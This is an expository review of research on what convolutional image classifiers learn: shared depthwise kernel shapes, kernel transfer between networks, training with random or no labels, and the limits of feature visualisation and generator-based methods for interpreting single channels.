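Initialisation can also affect how many kernels fall into clusters. When Babaiee and colleagues initialised ConvMixer with difference-of-Gaussians shapes, 96.03% of its kernels were in clusters after 50 epochs, compared with 56.65% when they used random weights. Accuracy was also higher, at 69.01% against 66.35%, but they ran the comparison only once. The difference-of-Gaussians kernels apparently changed little during training, so a high share of clustered kernels is weak evidence by itself that training pulls kernels towards these shapes.

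### Moving kernels between networks

If networks learn the same kernels whatever their task, one network's kernels should work in another. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues tested this on an ordinary convolutional network. They divided ImageNet into man-made and natural objects, trained a network on one half, froze its first n layers and retrained the rest on the other half. Performance fell as n grew, and researchers concluded that deeper layers become more specialised.

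In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with ConvNeXt Tiny. They trained it on man-made objects, moved its depthwise kernels to a new network, froze them and trained everything else on natural objects. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as for a network that learned its own kernels. Shuffling the transferred kernels across layers reduced accuracy only to 86.2%. Using only the kernels from the first three layers, repeated through the rest of the network, again gave 86.9%.

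The comparison with 2014 is imperfect because freezing ordinary layers also freezes how they mix channels, whereas the pointwise layers in the ConvNeXt experiment could still adapt. Network size and training methods also matter, since a ResNet-50 kept 92.5% of its original accuracy with all 49 of its transferable convolutional layers frozen, while smaller ResNets kept much less.

Transfers between more distant datasets produced larger differences. For these, Babaiee and colleagues used the small ConvNeXt Femto and compared each transfer with a baseline network that reused frozen kernels from its own earlier training on the same data. The baseline accuracy on pet photographs was 52.4%. Kernels from food photographs raised it by 9.5 points and those from hand-drawn sketches by 11.5, but kernels from a small collection of flower photographs lowered it by 7.2. The flower kernels also reduced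 accuracy on food by 8.2 points. Changing the architecture did less harm than taking kernels from a small dataset. With kernels from a HorNet trained on food, the ConvNeXt pet classifier reached 55.5%, 3.1 points above its baseline.

From these results and the clusters, Babaiee and colleagues propose the "master key filters hypothesis", that there are sets of kernels that suit visual data in general and that depthwise kernels tend to converge to them regardless of dataset, task or architecture. The transfers support the claim that some kernels are widely useful, but they fit less well with "regardless of dataset", because the source of the kernels clearly mattered. Babaiee and colleagues attribute this to the size of the source dataset. Larger sources usually gave better kernels, though ImageNet, by far the largest, improved pet accuracy by only 3.6 points. A version of the hypothesis limited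 to networks trained on enough varied images would fit the evidence better.

### Reducing the set to eight

The clusters still allow endless variation in width and detail. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025), the group asks how few distinct shapes a network needs. They took a short list of candidate kernels from an autoencoder's decoder and replaced every depthwise kernel y in a trained network with the best approximation of the form

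y ≈ ax + b

where x is a candidate, a rescales it and b adds the same constant to every weight. If x is centred and has length 1, the best a is the sum of the products of corresponding weights in x and y, and the best b is the mean of y.

For the row y = (0, 1, 5) and the candidate x = (−1, 0, 1), the best fit ax + b has a = 2.5 and b = 2, which gives (−0.5, 2, 4.5) and leaves errors of 0.5, −1 and 0.5. Here a applies to x as written, before scaling to length 1. A negative a reverses the candidate's signs, so one candidate can match both on-centre and off-centre kernels.

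The group started with 50 evenly spaced decoder outputs as candidates and tested them on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. They removed each candidate in turn, measured the network's classification accuracy, and discarded the one whose removal lowered it least. Repeating this changed accuracy little until about ten candidates were left, and accuracy dropped sharply below about eight. They then took the best ten, added four similar shapes around each, and ran the search again to get the final eight.

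The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The middle columns show results for the trained network with only its depthwise kernels changed. The last column shows results for a network trained with the eight chosen kernels frozen.

| Network | Distinct kernels | Original | 10 evenly spaced | 8 chosen | 8 random | 8 chosen, network trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 2,944 | 80.3 | 23.4 | 73.1 | 0.11 | 80.2 |
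| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0 | 1.0 | 76.7 | 0.10 | 82.7 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 27,072 | 85.8 | 3.0 | 81.2 | 0.12 | 85.4 |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3 | 2.0 | 82.8 | 0.09 | not reported |
| HorNet Tiny | 11,488 | 82.3 | 66.3 | 76.0 | 0.96 | 81.8 |

ConvNeXt V2 Huge loses only 3.5 points of accuracy when eight shapes replace almost 50,000 kernels without retraining. HorNet also keeps most of its accuracy, even though the search never used it. A separate search on ConvNeXt V2 Pico found a similar set of eight.

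The comparison with random kernels is less informative than the gap between 82.8% and 0.09% suggests. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes scores 0.1%, so the random kernels reduced accuracy to chance, as expected. If their weights are independent, the best of eight random 7×7 kernels typically explains only about 6% of a learned kernel's variation, so the approximation is mostly the constant b. Almost any eight shapes that fit the learned kernels well would do better. A harder test would compare the chosen kernels with eight cluster averages, or with eight shapes chosen for fit alone. The ten evenly spaced candidates come closest to such a test, and their failure in ConvNeXt V2 shows that a general resemblance to the learned kernels is not enough.

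The search also used class labels. Babaiee and colleagues call it unsupervised, which is true of the autoencoder but not of the selection by classification accuracy. The eight selected shapes are those that best preserve one network's classification accuracy on ImageNet, and a criterion that didn't use labels might have kept others.

Selecting kernels by accuracy also separates shapes that the earlier clustering would have grouped together. In the published weights, the kernel identified as a difference of Gaussians and the one identified as a narrow Gaussian have a cosine similarity of about 0.91. Their dissimilarity of 0.09 is far below the clustering limit of 0.3, yet the search kept both. They differ mainly in the four pixels next to the centre, which are slightly negative in one and about 0.15 in the other. Small differences in shape can evidently matter for later layers that have adapted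 to them.

Restricting the kernels to eight shapes barely reduced accuracy on ImageNet when the rest of the network could adapt. On small datasets, the restriction improved accuracy. ConvNeXt Femto reached 66.4% on pets with the eight frozen kernels, compared with 36.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with all its depthwise kernels transferred from an ImageNet network. On CIFAR-10, which has many more training images, the eight kernels were slightly worse than ordinary training (96.3% against 96.9%).

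The improvement on pets suggests that the eight kernels are useful, but it also counts against the idea that networks converge to them regardless of dataset. If the pet network had learned equally good kernels on its own, supplying these eight would not have added 30 points. The study gives no error bars, on the grounds that repeated ImageNet training would have cost too much.

### Gaussian models of the eight

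Lindeberg and colleagues address that gap with three training runs per condition, and also ask whether a formula can replace the eight learned shapes. They draw on scale-space theory, which derives Gaussian smoothing and its derivatives from general requirements on how a visual system should treat images at different levels of detail. A sampled bell curve is a poor approximation when the curve is narrower than a pixel, so they use a version of the Gaussian designed for pixel grids. In one dimension it is

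T(n; σ) = e^(−σ²) I_n(σ²)

where n is the distance from the centre in pixels, σ sets the width, and I_n is a modified Bessel function. Multiplying a horizontal and a vertical copy gives the two-dimensional kernel.

Four of the eight learned kernels smooth the image slightly and take the difference between adjacent pixels, one for each direction (up, down, left and right). Two others smooth more and take differences centred on a pixel, one horizontally and one vertically. Another sharpens the image by subtracting a multiple of its smoothed second derivative from it. The last only smooths the image.

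Lindeberg and colleagues checked predictions from the theory against the learned weights. For a first derivative of a Gaussian, the spread of the absolute weights along the direction of the derivative should be twice the spread across it. The measured ratios for the two centred difference kernels are about 2.08 and 2.05. For differences between adjacent pixels, the average position of the absolute weights should be half a pixel from the centre. The match is looser here, with learned offsets between 0.56 and 0.69 pixels.

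In a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, without retraining, the best set of formulas gave 65.70% accuracy, compared with 76.7% for the eight learned shapes. The gap almost closed when Lindeberg and colleagues froze the kernels and trained the rest of the network. Accuracy then averaged 82.79% for the original design, 82.70% for the eight learned shapes and 82.55% for the formulas. Making the widths trainable raised the formulas' accuracy only to 82.61%. The exact kernel weights therefore matter very little when the rest of the network can adjust to them, although they matter a good deal in a network already tuned to them.

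However, the frozen networks relied on earlier training. Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained network to decide which of the eight shapes each channel should have, and took the other starting weights from a pretrained network. The result shows that eight formulas are enough for high accuracy with that prior training, but not that an untrained network would arrive at the same arrangement. Babaiee and Kiasari co-authored this study and all the other depthwise studies above, so replication by a separate group would strengthen the case.

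The network also uses the eight shapes unevenly. Of its 6,624 depthwise kernels, 4,176 are closest to plain smoothing and 915 to sharpening. More than three quarters therefore have a strong centre and weak surroundings, and change the maps they receive fairly little. The agreement between networks may be partly because many channels in every network need little spatial processing.

### What the shared shapes leave out

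A kernel's shape is intrinsic to a network in that anyone can read it from the weights, and replacing it changes the network's output. But a shape that every network shares cannot explain why one network recognises pets and another recognises food. Natural photographs of any subject contain edges and spots, and convolution applies the same kernel at every position, so common shapes may reflect images and architecture more than any particular network.

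Babaiee and colleagues found direct evidence that architecture influences which kernel shapes a network learns. Within most model families, the mix of clusters was similar across model sizes and training sets, but it differed between families. Cross-shaped kernels are common in ConvNeXt V2 and much rarer in EfficientNet-B4. Almost all the networks with 5×5 kernels learned some square patterns positioned towards a corner, but no network with 7×7 kernels did.

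This is closer to weak universality than to strong, since similar kernels do not imply that two networks represent images in similar ways.

The differences between networks may lie mostly in the channel mixing. The depthwise kernels of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny contain 6,624 × 49 = 324,576 weights, about 1% of the network's 28 million. In the transfer tests, this 1% could come from unrelated images or from shuffled layers with little loss, provided the remaining weights were trainable. Training the other 99% must then be enough to separate one class from another.

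Babaiee and colleagues looked for this content by reversing the transfer, freezing the pointwise layers and training the depthwise kernels around them. Accuracy on food fell from 87.6% to 63.6% even when the frozen layers came from a network trained on the same food photographs, so specialisation to another dataset can't explain the loss. They suspect an optimisation problem, because layers that adapted to each other during training are hard to fit back together once some of them are frozen. The kernels learned under this constraint were also noisier. The experiment shows that the pointwise layers are harder to reuse than the depthwise kernels, but not how much of the pointwise layers' content is specific to particular classes.

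Mixing can also make up for unsuitable kernels. Suppose 49 channels carry the same map and each has a random 7×7 kernel. The 49 kernels are almost certain to be linearly independent, so weighted sums of them can produce any 7×7 kernel, including all of the chosen eight. A pointwise layer can apply these sums by weighting the channels' outputs, provided nothing nonlinear comes between the depthwise and pointwise layers. Real layers don't hold 49 exact copies of each map, but an earlier pointwise layer can create partial copies. Gavrikov and Keuper cite similar work from 2019, in which 1×1 layers blended a fixed set of kernels to replace learned ones.

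Accuracy fell to 0.09% with eight random kernels, but the mixing weights in that experiment had adapted to other kernels and could not change, so the result does not show whether networks need the eight shapes. A fair test would freeze random kernels before training and let the mixing weights adapt to them. If such a network came close to ordinary accuracy, the eight shapes would be convenient but not necessary.

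## Kernels of networks trained without labels or with random ones

Cazenavette and colleagues ran something close to this test in 2022. According to *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, they froze a network's spatial kernels at their random starting values, trained only the channel mixing, and got similar performance. Good performance therefore doesn't require the familiar kernel shapes, although training commonly produces them. To find out whether the images or the labels shape a classifier's kernels, researchers can keep the images and scramble or remove the labels.

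### Random labels

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assigned every training image a random class. Such labels carry no information about what the images show, but a network can still fit them by memorising the images. In one experiment, they trained a VGG-16 on 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, then trained it further on 25,000 different images with either real or random labels. They avoided data augmentation (cropping, flipping or otherwise altering the images) because it amounts to weak supervision about which changes don't matter.

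Their main result relates first-layer kernels to the covariance of the inputs, a table of how strongly each pair of input values varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the variation is uncorrelated. Suppose a patch has two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. One eigenvector is (1, 1), the brightness the pixels share, and the other is (1, −1), the difference between them. With both eigenvectors scaled to length 1, the variance is 1.9 along the first and 0.1 along the second.

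Maennel and colleagues prove that first-layer weights trained on random labels have a covariance with the same eigenvectors as that of the inputs. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs with mean zero and starting weights whose distribution is the same in every direction. It relies on symmetry, which is easy to see in the two-pixel case. Reversing the sign of every patch's difference leaves the distribution of patches, the random labels and the distribution of starting weights unchanged. The distribution of trained kernels must therefore also stay the same, so a kernel's shared and difference components must be uncorrelated. The argument fails with real labels because reversing the differences could turn patches typical of one class into patches typical of another.

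In experiments on CIFAR-10, however, first-layer kernels also aligned with the patches when networks were trained with real labels, and much more closely than with a random set of directions. Maennel and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the patches. A 3×3 patch is nearly independent of the image's label, since a few pixels of a cat look much like a few pixels of a truck.

The alignment does not determine how much the kernels vary along each eigenvector. It also describes a population of kernels, so a single kernel need not look like any eigenvector. Maennel and colleagues pooled the first-layer kernels of 70 networks to make the resemblance visible.

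For deeper layers, *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* compares VGG networks trained on ImageNet with true and with random labels. It averages the covariance of the spatial weights over all pairs of channels and finds the same set of eigenvectors in both cases, slightly distorted under random labels. In the two-pixel example, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) for any nonzero correlation if the pixels have equal variance. Some of the agreement between networks may likewise come from symmetries that almost any collection of images has, so it is weaker evidence of shared learning than it seems.

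After training on random labels, the VGG-16 often learned its second set of images faster than a network that started from scratch. This held even when Maennel and colleagues rescaled its weights to their original size to rule out a simple effect of larger weights. In a small network, they reproduced the gain without training on random labels by calculating each layer's starting weights from the covariance of that layer's inputs. After 100 training steps, test accuracy was 40% with all three convolutional layers prepared this way and 31% with ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the gap had narrowed to 56% against 53%.

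The first round of training slowed the second when the scale of the starting weights and the number of random classes were different. Many channels in the later layers stopped responding to any image soon after the switch. Wider layers reduced the problem. Late layers can evidently become specialised even when the labels are random.

### Training without labels

Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, introduced DeepCluster, which trains a network on clusters of its own activations instead of class labels. The method runs all the images through the network, sorts the activations into 10,000 clusters, trains the network to predict each image's cluster, and repeats. It works because even random convolutional weights preserve some information about the images, which the first clusters capture.

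When an AlexNet was trained this way on ordinary colour images, most of its first-layer kernels captured only colour. Caron and colleagues therefore put a fixed Sobel filter in front of the network to remove colour and increase local contrast, and the first layer then learned edge detectors. The images and training method were unchanged, so the preprocessing determined what kind of kernel appeared. In the last convolutional layer, some channels responded to particular kinds of object, and others to drawings or blurred backgrounds.

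The clusters matched ImageNet's classes more closely as training went on, although the method never used those classes. But people had chosen ImageNet's images to fill a balanced set of object classes, and Caron and colleagues picked the number of clusters by accuracy on a labelled dataset. To test the influence of the choice of images, they trained on a million random photographs from Flickr. The score for recognising objects in Pascal photographs fell from 73.7% to 69.3%, still above the best earlier method without labels (67.7%).

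Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, trained networks only on altered copies of a single photograph, which they cropped, rescaled, rotated and recoloured to produce more than a million images. The resulting first-layer kernels were edge detectors and colour blobs much like those of a classifier.

The table shows how well a simple classifier recognises ImageNet classes from the frozen activations of each AlexNet layer, in per cent.

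| Training of the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepCluster, measured by Caron and colleagues | 12.9 | 29.2 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 36.1 |
| DeepCluster, measured by Asano and colleagues | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |

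The two measurements of DeepCluster differ by up to 5.5 points, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between DeepCluster and training with class labels at the fifth layer is at least 14 points, too large to be explained by this variation. At the first layer, training on one photograph is enough to match training with class labels.

Asano and colleagues make a similar claim for the first few layers together, which their ImageNet results support less well. At the second layer the single photograph is almost five points behind class labels. When they froze the first two layers and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet with labels, accuracy was 52.5% with layers from the photograph, 42.6% with random layers, and 59.4% for a fully supervised network. (Unlike Cazenavette and colleagues, they froze the channel mixing too.)

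The alterations made to the photograph also supplied information. The researchers chose alterations that good features should ignore, which built some knowledge about images into the training without labels. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, training on one unaltered image barely improved on random weights, and rescaling helped more than any other single alteration.

### Comparing channels and whole representations

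Matching channels to annotations shows more directly what they respond to. Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to 12 self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that people can construct from images, video or sound without labelling anything. These networks had few object channels, but their channels varied with the task. A network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour channels, since its input contained no colour. One that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame had some channels for people and cars, which often make the sounds.

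These were early methods, nearly all tested on AlexNet, so the scarcity of object channels may not apply to later ones. The scoring also favours supervised networks, because annotators and the people who design class labels tend to name the same things. Networks can learn object channels without class labels if they get similar information in another form. A ResNet-18 that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch to write captions had many.

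A newer comparison finds more agreement, but at the level of whole representations. Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks from the same starting weights, with the same images in the same order and the same alterations. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to two altered versions of one image and different activations to other images. The loss for one image is

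loss = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ) )

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the two versions, the s_j are similarities to items in the current batch, and τ is a constant that controls how much the closest items count. Without labels, the sum includes every other item in the batch. In the supervised variant, it leaves out all items of the same class, so the network no longer has to push two cats apart.

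With 1,000 equally common classes, only about one item in 1,000 shares the image's class, so the two losses are almost the same. Luthra and colleagues prove a limit on how much the two networks' tables of similarities between images can differ, and this limit tightens with more classes. In one of their examples, the directions for one class in the two networks' representations were 27.8 degrees apart, while the weights were 85.7 degrees apart, which is nearly perpendicular. The self-supervised networks were less similar to networks trained with ordinary classification, so the close agreement applies mainly to a form of supervision designed to resemble contrastive learning.

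Their measures also can't show that the two networks have the same channels. Rotating all the activations leaves the similarities between images unchanged, but it can destroy the matches between single channels and concepts, as it did in AlexNet. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) also analyses whole representations. It examines which categories self-supervised convolutional networks confuse after seeing only a few examples, and finds a structure close to human judgements of meaning. Class-like structure can therefore arise without class labels, but it need not appear in individual channels.

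### How the training target affects the weights

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, propose a general relation between a layer's kernels and what the network's output depends on. They call it the convolutional neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an assumed form that one then tests. For layer ℓ it is

W_ℓᵀW_ℓ ∝ Σ_p Σ_(i,j) g_p,ij g_p,ijᵀ

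Each row of the matrix W_ℓ holds all the weights that produce one output channel. The left side measures how these weights vary together across the layer's output channels (their covariance without subtracting the mean). On the right, g_p,ij is the gradient of the network's output for image p with respect to the patch at position (i, j) in the layer's input. It lists how much the output would change if each number in the patch rose slightly. Multiplying the gradient by its transpose gives an outer product, a table of the products of all pairs of entries, which is summed over images and positions. The equation means that the kernels should respond most strongly to the patch patterns that most affect the output.

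Beaglehole and colleagues calculated both sides for networks trained on ImageNet and found a correlation above 0.9 in every convolutional layer of AlexNet and VGG-13. Part of this agreement is expected because the right side already contains the kernels. By the chain rule, g equals Wᵀd, where d is the gradient with respect to the layer's output channels at that position, before the nonlinear function, so the right side is Wᵀ(Σ d dᵀ)W. The correlation was higher after training than before, which is more informative than the high values alone.

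They also prove a version of the relation for a single training step, which shows where the labels enter. The proof starts from kernels that are all zero, uses squared error, and assumes that the output is initially equally sensitive to every patch position. After one step, every kernel is a multiple of the same vector,

u = Σ_p y_p s_p

where y_p is the label of image p, written as a number, and s_p is the sum of its patches. Both sides of the relation are then proportional to uuᵀ.

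If two images are single patches, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), with labels +1 and −1, then u is (−1, 0, 1), an edge kernel. If both labels are +1, u is (1, 0, 1), which can't distinguish the two images. The images are the same in both cases, so the difference in u comes only from the labels.

The same formula connects this result to random labels. If each label is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the product of two different images' labels averages to zero, so the average of uuᵀ is Σ s_p s_pᵀ, which contains only image statistics. Real labels have nearly the same effect on a first layer if small patches are almost independent of the labels, but a much larger effect on layers whose inputs already differ between classes.

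Edge detectors appeared even without a neural network. Beaglehole and colleagues repeatedly fitted a kernel machine (unrelated to convolution kernels) to photographs of house numbers and used its gradients to reweight the patches. The resulting weighting also picked out edges in ImageNet photographs. They conclude that edge detectors come from the task rather than from a particular architecture. The single-photograph experiment suggests that the task need not involve classes.

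Later work shows that the ansatz doesn't hold for all networks. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) studies the original version for fully connected networks, which concerns the first layer and gradients with respect to the whole input. It proves that in networks of L layers without nonlinear functions, the weight side is proportional to the gradient side raised to the power 1/L. The eigenvectors still agree, but their relative strengths differ. With two layers, for example, strengths of 16 and 1 on the gradient side become 4 and 1 on the weight side. The paper also constructs nonlinear networks that fit their training data as closely as desired and violate the relation. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives an alternative from first principles for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The high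 correlations in ImageNet networks remain a useful observation, but they don't show that the ansatz holds for every trained network.

### From the first layer to the last

Image statistics, together with choices such as preprocessing and data augmentation, largely determine first-layer kernels and the common spatial patterns in later layers. Labels have more influence on how the later layers mix channels. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* isolates this mixing by giving every network the same frozen spatial kernels. It rotates one network's activations to match another's as closely as possible, then compares the covariances of their mixing weights. A score of 0 is the similarity expected after a random rotation, and 1 is about the highest that sampling noise allows.

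A network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels had a similarity score of only about 0.2. Two networks trained on different random labels were much more alike up to the fifth layer. Networks trained on separate sets of 100 ImageNet classes were also much more alike over a range of layers, though their similarity decreased towards the output. In the early and middle layers, then, it matters a good deal whether the labels relate to the images, but less which classes they name.

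Caron and colleagues' results on scene recognition fit this pattern. Accuracy rose from 43.3% at the fourth layer to 44.6% at the fifth with features from an AlexNet trained on scene labels. It fell slightly, from 39.4% to 38.7%, with features from one trained on ImageNet's object labels, and fell further, from 37.5% to 33.1%, with DeepCluster's features. Last layers therefore seem to specialise in the training target, whether or not people supplied it.

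Analysing a classifier without labels therefore doesn't make its features independent of them. For example, researchers can compute the gradients in the ansatz from unlabelled images, but these gradients describe a function that the labels helped to shape. The same is true of clusters of a classifier's kernels or directions in its activations. To find out whether a feature depends on class labels, researchers need a second network trained on the same images without labels. They would have to look for the feature by comparing the two networks' responses to images, since the weights can be almost perpendicular even when both networks start from the same weights.

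## Reading single channels through generated images

Comparing two networks shows how similar their responses are, but not what any one channel responds to. To find that out, researchers usually look at images. Two kinds require neither class labels nor concept annotations: the probe images that activate the channel most, and an artificial image that a program generates to activate it strongly.

### Top-activating images and optimised images

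An analyst can easily find a channel's top-activating images by running the probe images through the network, ranking them by the channel's highest activation at any position, and looking at the first nine or so. These images activate the channel, but the analyst still has to guess which of their shared contents caused the activation, as with the dog and the tennis ball. They also cover only the top of the channel's range. If a channel responds strongly to clocks and half as strongly to cauliflowers, all nine images may show clocks.

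An optimised image, also called a feature visualisation, is the solution to

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the channel's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program starts from noise, calculates how each pixel affects this total, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. It needs no probe images, so it can reveal a pattern that the available collection lacks.

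One weakness of this method is that a generated image can show detail the kernel ignores. For pixels between 0 and 1, the edge kernel with rows (−1, 0, 1) has a largest possible response of 3, and a patch with rows (0, m, 1) reaches it for any value of m. Optimisation therefore leaves the middle column at its starting noise, or at whatever value minimises the penalty. A viewer may see a smooth ramp or a sharp line in the result, but the kernel responds equally to both.

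An optimised image also shows only one peak of the channel's response. Hesse and colleagues point out that the image for a polysemantic channel may show one concept and hide the other, or blend the two into something hard to interpret. Borowski and colleagues found in 2021 that natural example images explained channel activations better than the best optimised images of the time.

### When an optimised image misleads

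Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether an optimised image has to reflect a channel's normal behaviour at all. They built circuits into networks that made the optimised image show an arbitrary pattern, unrelated to what the channel did on natural images. A simplified circuit of this kind is

F = max(0, A − cS) + max(0, D − c(1 − S))

Here A is the activation of an ordinary channel, D is that of a decoy, and c is a constant larger than any activation. S is 0 for natural images and 1 for artificial ones. Optimisation starts from noise, where S is 1 and F equals D, so it moves towards the pattern that most activates the decoy. Top-activating photographs would expose the trick, because on photographs S is 0 and F equals A.

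There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce a decoy, so these circuits show that decoys are possible but not that they are common. Geirhos and colleagues also found that unmanipulated networks process optimised and natural images very differently. This matters more for ordinary networks, because it means an optimised image can excite a channel by a route that photographs seldom take. The paper also proves that feature visualisation can reliably explain only a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. Intuitively, knowing where a function peaks tells us little about its values elsewhere unless we already know something about its form.

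Newer methods are designed to keep the optimised image closer to real ones. *VITAL* (Gorgun, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), for example, guides the optimisation with statistics of the features that real images produce. This may make the generated images more representative, but it doesn't remove the mathematical limit.

### Pictures from a linked generator

A trained image generator offers a stronger constraint, since nearly everything it produces looks like a photograph. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) connects a classifier to StyleGAN-XL, a generator trained to make images of all the ImageNet classes. StyleGAN-XL turns a list of numbers w, called a style code, into an image, and small changes in the code change the image gradually.

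They studied the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 units. Each unit is one channel averaged over all image positions. For several classes they generated 5,000 images per class, all of which the classifier labelled correctly, and recorded the activations r for each image. They then used linear regression to predict the style code from the activations:

w̃ = Ar + b

To examine unit j, they take the activations for one image and vary that unit's value between the lowest and highest observed. They then convert each altered set of activations into a style code and generate an image from it. The procedure takes little compute because neither the classifier nor the generator needs retraining.

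The linear map has a consequence for interpreting the pictures. If e_j is a list with 1 for unit j and 0 for every other unit, then

A(r + δe_j) + b = (Ar + b) + δA_j

where A_j is column j of A. Raising unit j by δ shifts the style code by the same amount in the same direction, whichever image one starts from. Wehrheim and colleagues report, for instance, that a single unit changed the size of the cap in several kinds of fungus. Such consistency is partly built into the method. It isn't guaranteed, though, because the generator can turn the same shift into different visible changes in different images.

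Two checks support using a linear map. Images cluster by class to a similar degree in the classifier's activations and in the style codes, and the similarities between images are highly correlated across the two spaces. When Wehrheim and colleagues passed an image through the classifier, the linear map and the generator, the result closely resembled the original. Both checks apply to activations that actual images produce. Changing one unit while holding the other 2,047 fixed may give a combination that no image produces, in which case the map is extrapolating.

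### Measuring what changed

Nobody can inspect image sequences for 2,048 units across many examples, so Wehrheim and colleagues automate the comparison in two ways. The label-free one uses PUMP, a program that finds matching points in two images. It first estimates and removes the overall shift, rotation and scaling between the original and altered images. A second round of matching then gives a field of arrows showing which parts moved, such as ears growing longer. A person still has to interpret the arrows to say what the change is.

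The other method divides each image into parts with a small segmentation network, trained on five hand-labelled images per class for some of the classes. It measures the area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle of nine parts, such as the eyes, ears and legs, giving 45 numbers per image. To test whether a unit affects one part or many, they calculate the sparsity of the changes x in k measurements:

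s(x) = (√k − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1)

‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. When the areas of nine parts are measured, k is 9. A unit that changes only the ears then scores (3 − 1)/2 = 1, one that changes the ears and legs equally scores 0.79, and one that changes all nine parts equally scores 0.

For several breeds of dog, Wehrheim and colleagues took the median change over 100 images per breed. Only a few units, in the long tail of the distribution, were highly sparse, and the distribution varied by breed. The sparse units included ones for longer legs, larger eyes and longer ears. Grouping units by effect gave some clusters that changed one part and others that changed several. Snout, ear and head often changed together, while legs and body were easier to separate.

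This is evidence that some units have narrow effects, but not that all units in the layer do. The score doesn't account for the size of a change, so a unit that changes only the ears, and only slightly, still gets a perfect 1. It also doesn't count changes outside the nine parts. Some of the overlap may come from anatomy, since a dog with a larger head usually has a larger snout.

This analysis still depends on labels at several points. ImageNet's classes shaped both the classifier and the generator, whose style codes combine a class with random variation. Wehrheim and colleagues also used classes to choose which images to generate and keep. The segmentation network depends on annotations too. Only the point matching uses no labels itself, but it is applied to images that depend on them.

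### Changes that the generator adds

A generated picture can show a change that the unit does not encode. Suppose that, among the generator's dogs, leg length is 0.8 times ear length plus independent variation. One classifier unit measures ear length exactly, and no unit measures legs. The regression's best prediction of leg length is then 0.8 times the ear unit's value, so raising that unit by 1 lengthens the ears in the picture by 1 and the legs by 0.8.

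If a second unit measured leg length, the regression would predict leg length from that unit and give the ear unit a coefficient of zero. The false changes therefore tend to involve features that the layer fails to encode. They are hard to spot by eye because the generator makes them look natural. A dog with longer ears and legs looks more convincing than one with only longer ears.

Wehrheim and colleagues assume that classifiers also encode many of the features a generator can produce. This is plausible for two networks trained on the same kinds of image, but the method depends on it holding for each particular feature. They also expect that fitting the map to more varied classes would shift the revealed features towards larger scales. The classifier would be the same, so what the pictures show depends partly on which images are used to fit the map.

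The classifier can provide a partial check. Wehrheim and colleagues ran the altered images through it and called a unit relevant to a class if altering the unit changed that class's predicted probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to one breed and a few to several. Changing single units hardly changed the predicted probability for Border Collies. Varying the unit relevant to the most breeds changed features such as colour and snout length.

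But this test measures the effect of the whole new image, including anything the generator added. In ResNet-50, only one linear layer separates the penultimate units from the class scores, so the effect of raising one unit can be calculated without an image. Raising it by δ changes each score by δ times the weight that connects them. If the generated image has a much larger effect than this, other units must have changed too.

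The images can also fail to show a change that affects the classifier. Wehrheim and colleagues gradually changed the activations for a pug until the classifier predicted a Chihuahua. The probability jumped where the prediction switched, but the images on either side looked the same. An analyst therefore can't judge the importance of a change by how visible it is. The result doesn't prove that the generator left something out, because a classifier can switch abruptly after a tiny change.

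### Splitting polysemantic channels

A single channel can respond to several unrelated things, and better generated images don't solve this problem. The rotation experiment showed that single channels match concepts better than random directions do, but it didn't show that each channel has only one meaning. One approach is to replace the channels with new directions from a learned dictionary. Another is to keep the channel and divide its incoming weights, assuming that different concepts reach it through different channels of the previous layer.

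Hesse and colleagues use class labels to find channels that contribute to the scores of at least two classes. They average a channel's inputs from the previous layer separately for the two classes, and split the channel if the cosine similarity between the averages is below 0.5. The channel for clocks and cauliflowers is just below this threshold, at 0.47.

A made-up channel with three inputs shows how the split works. Its activation before the nonlinear function is 3p + 2q + t, where p responds to clocks, q to cauliflowers and t to both. Hesse and colleagues replace it with three channels:

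clock = 3p + t, cauliflower = 2q + t, residual = t

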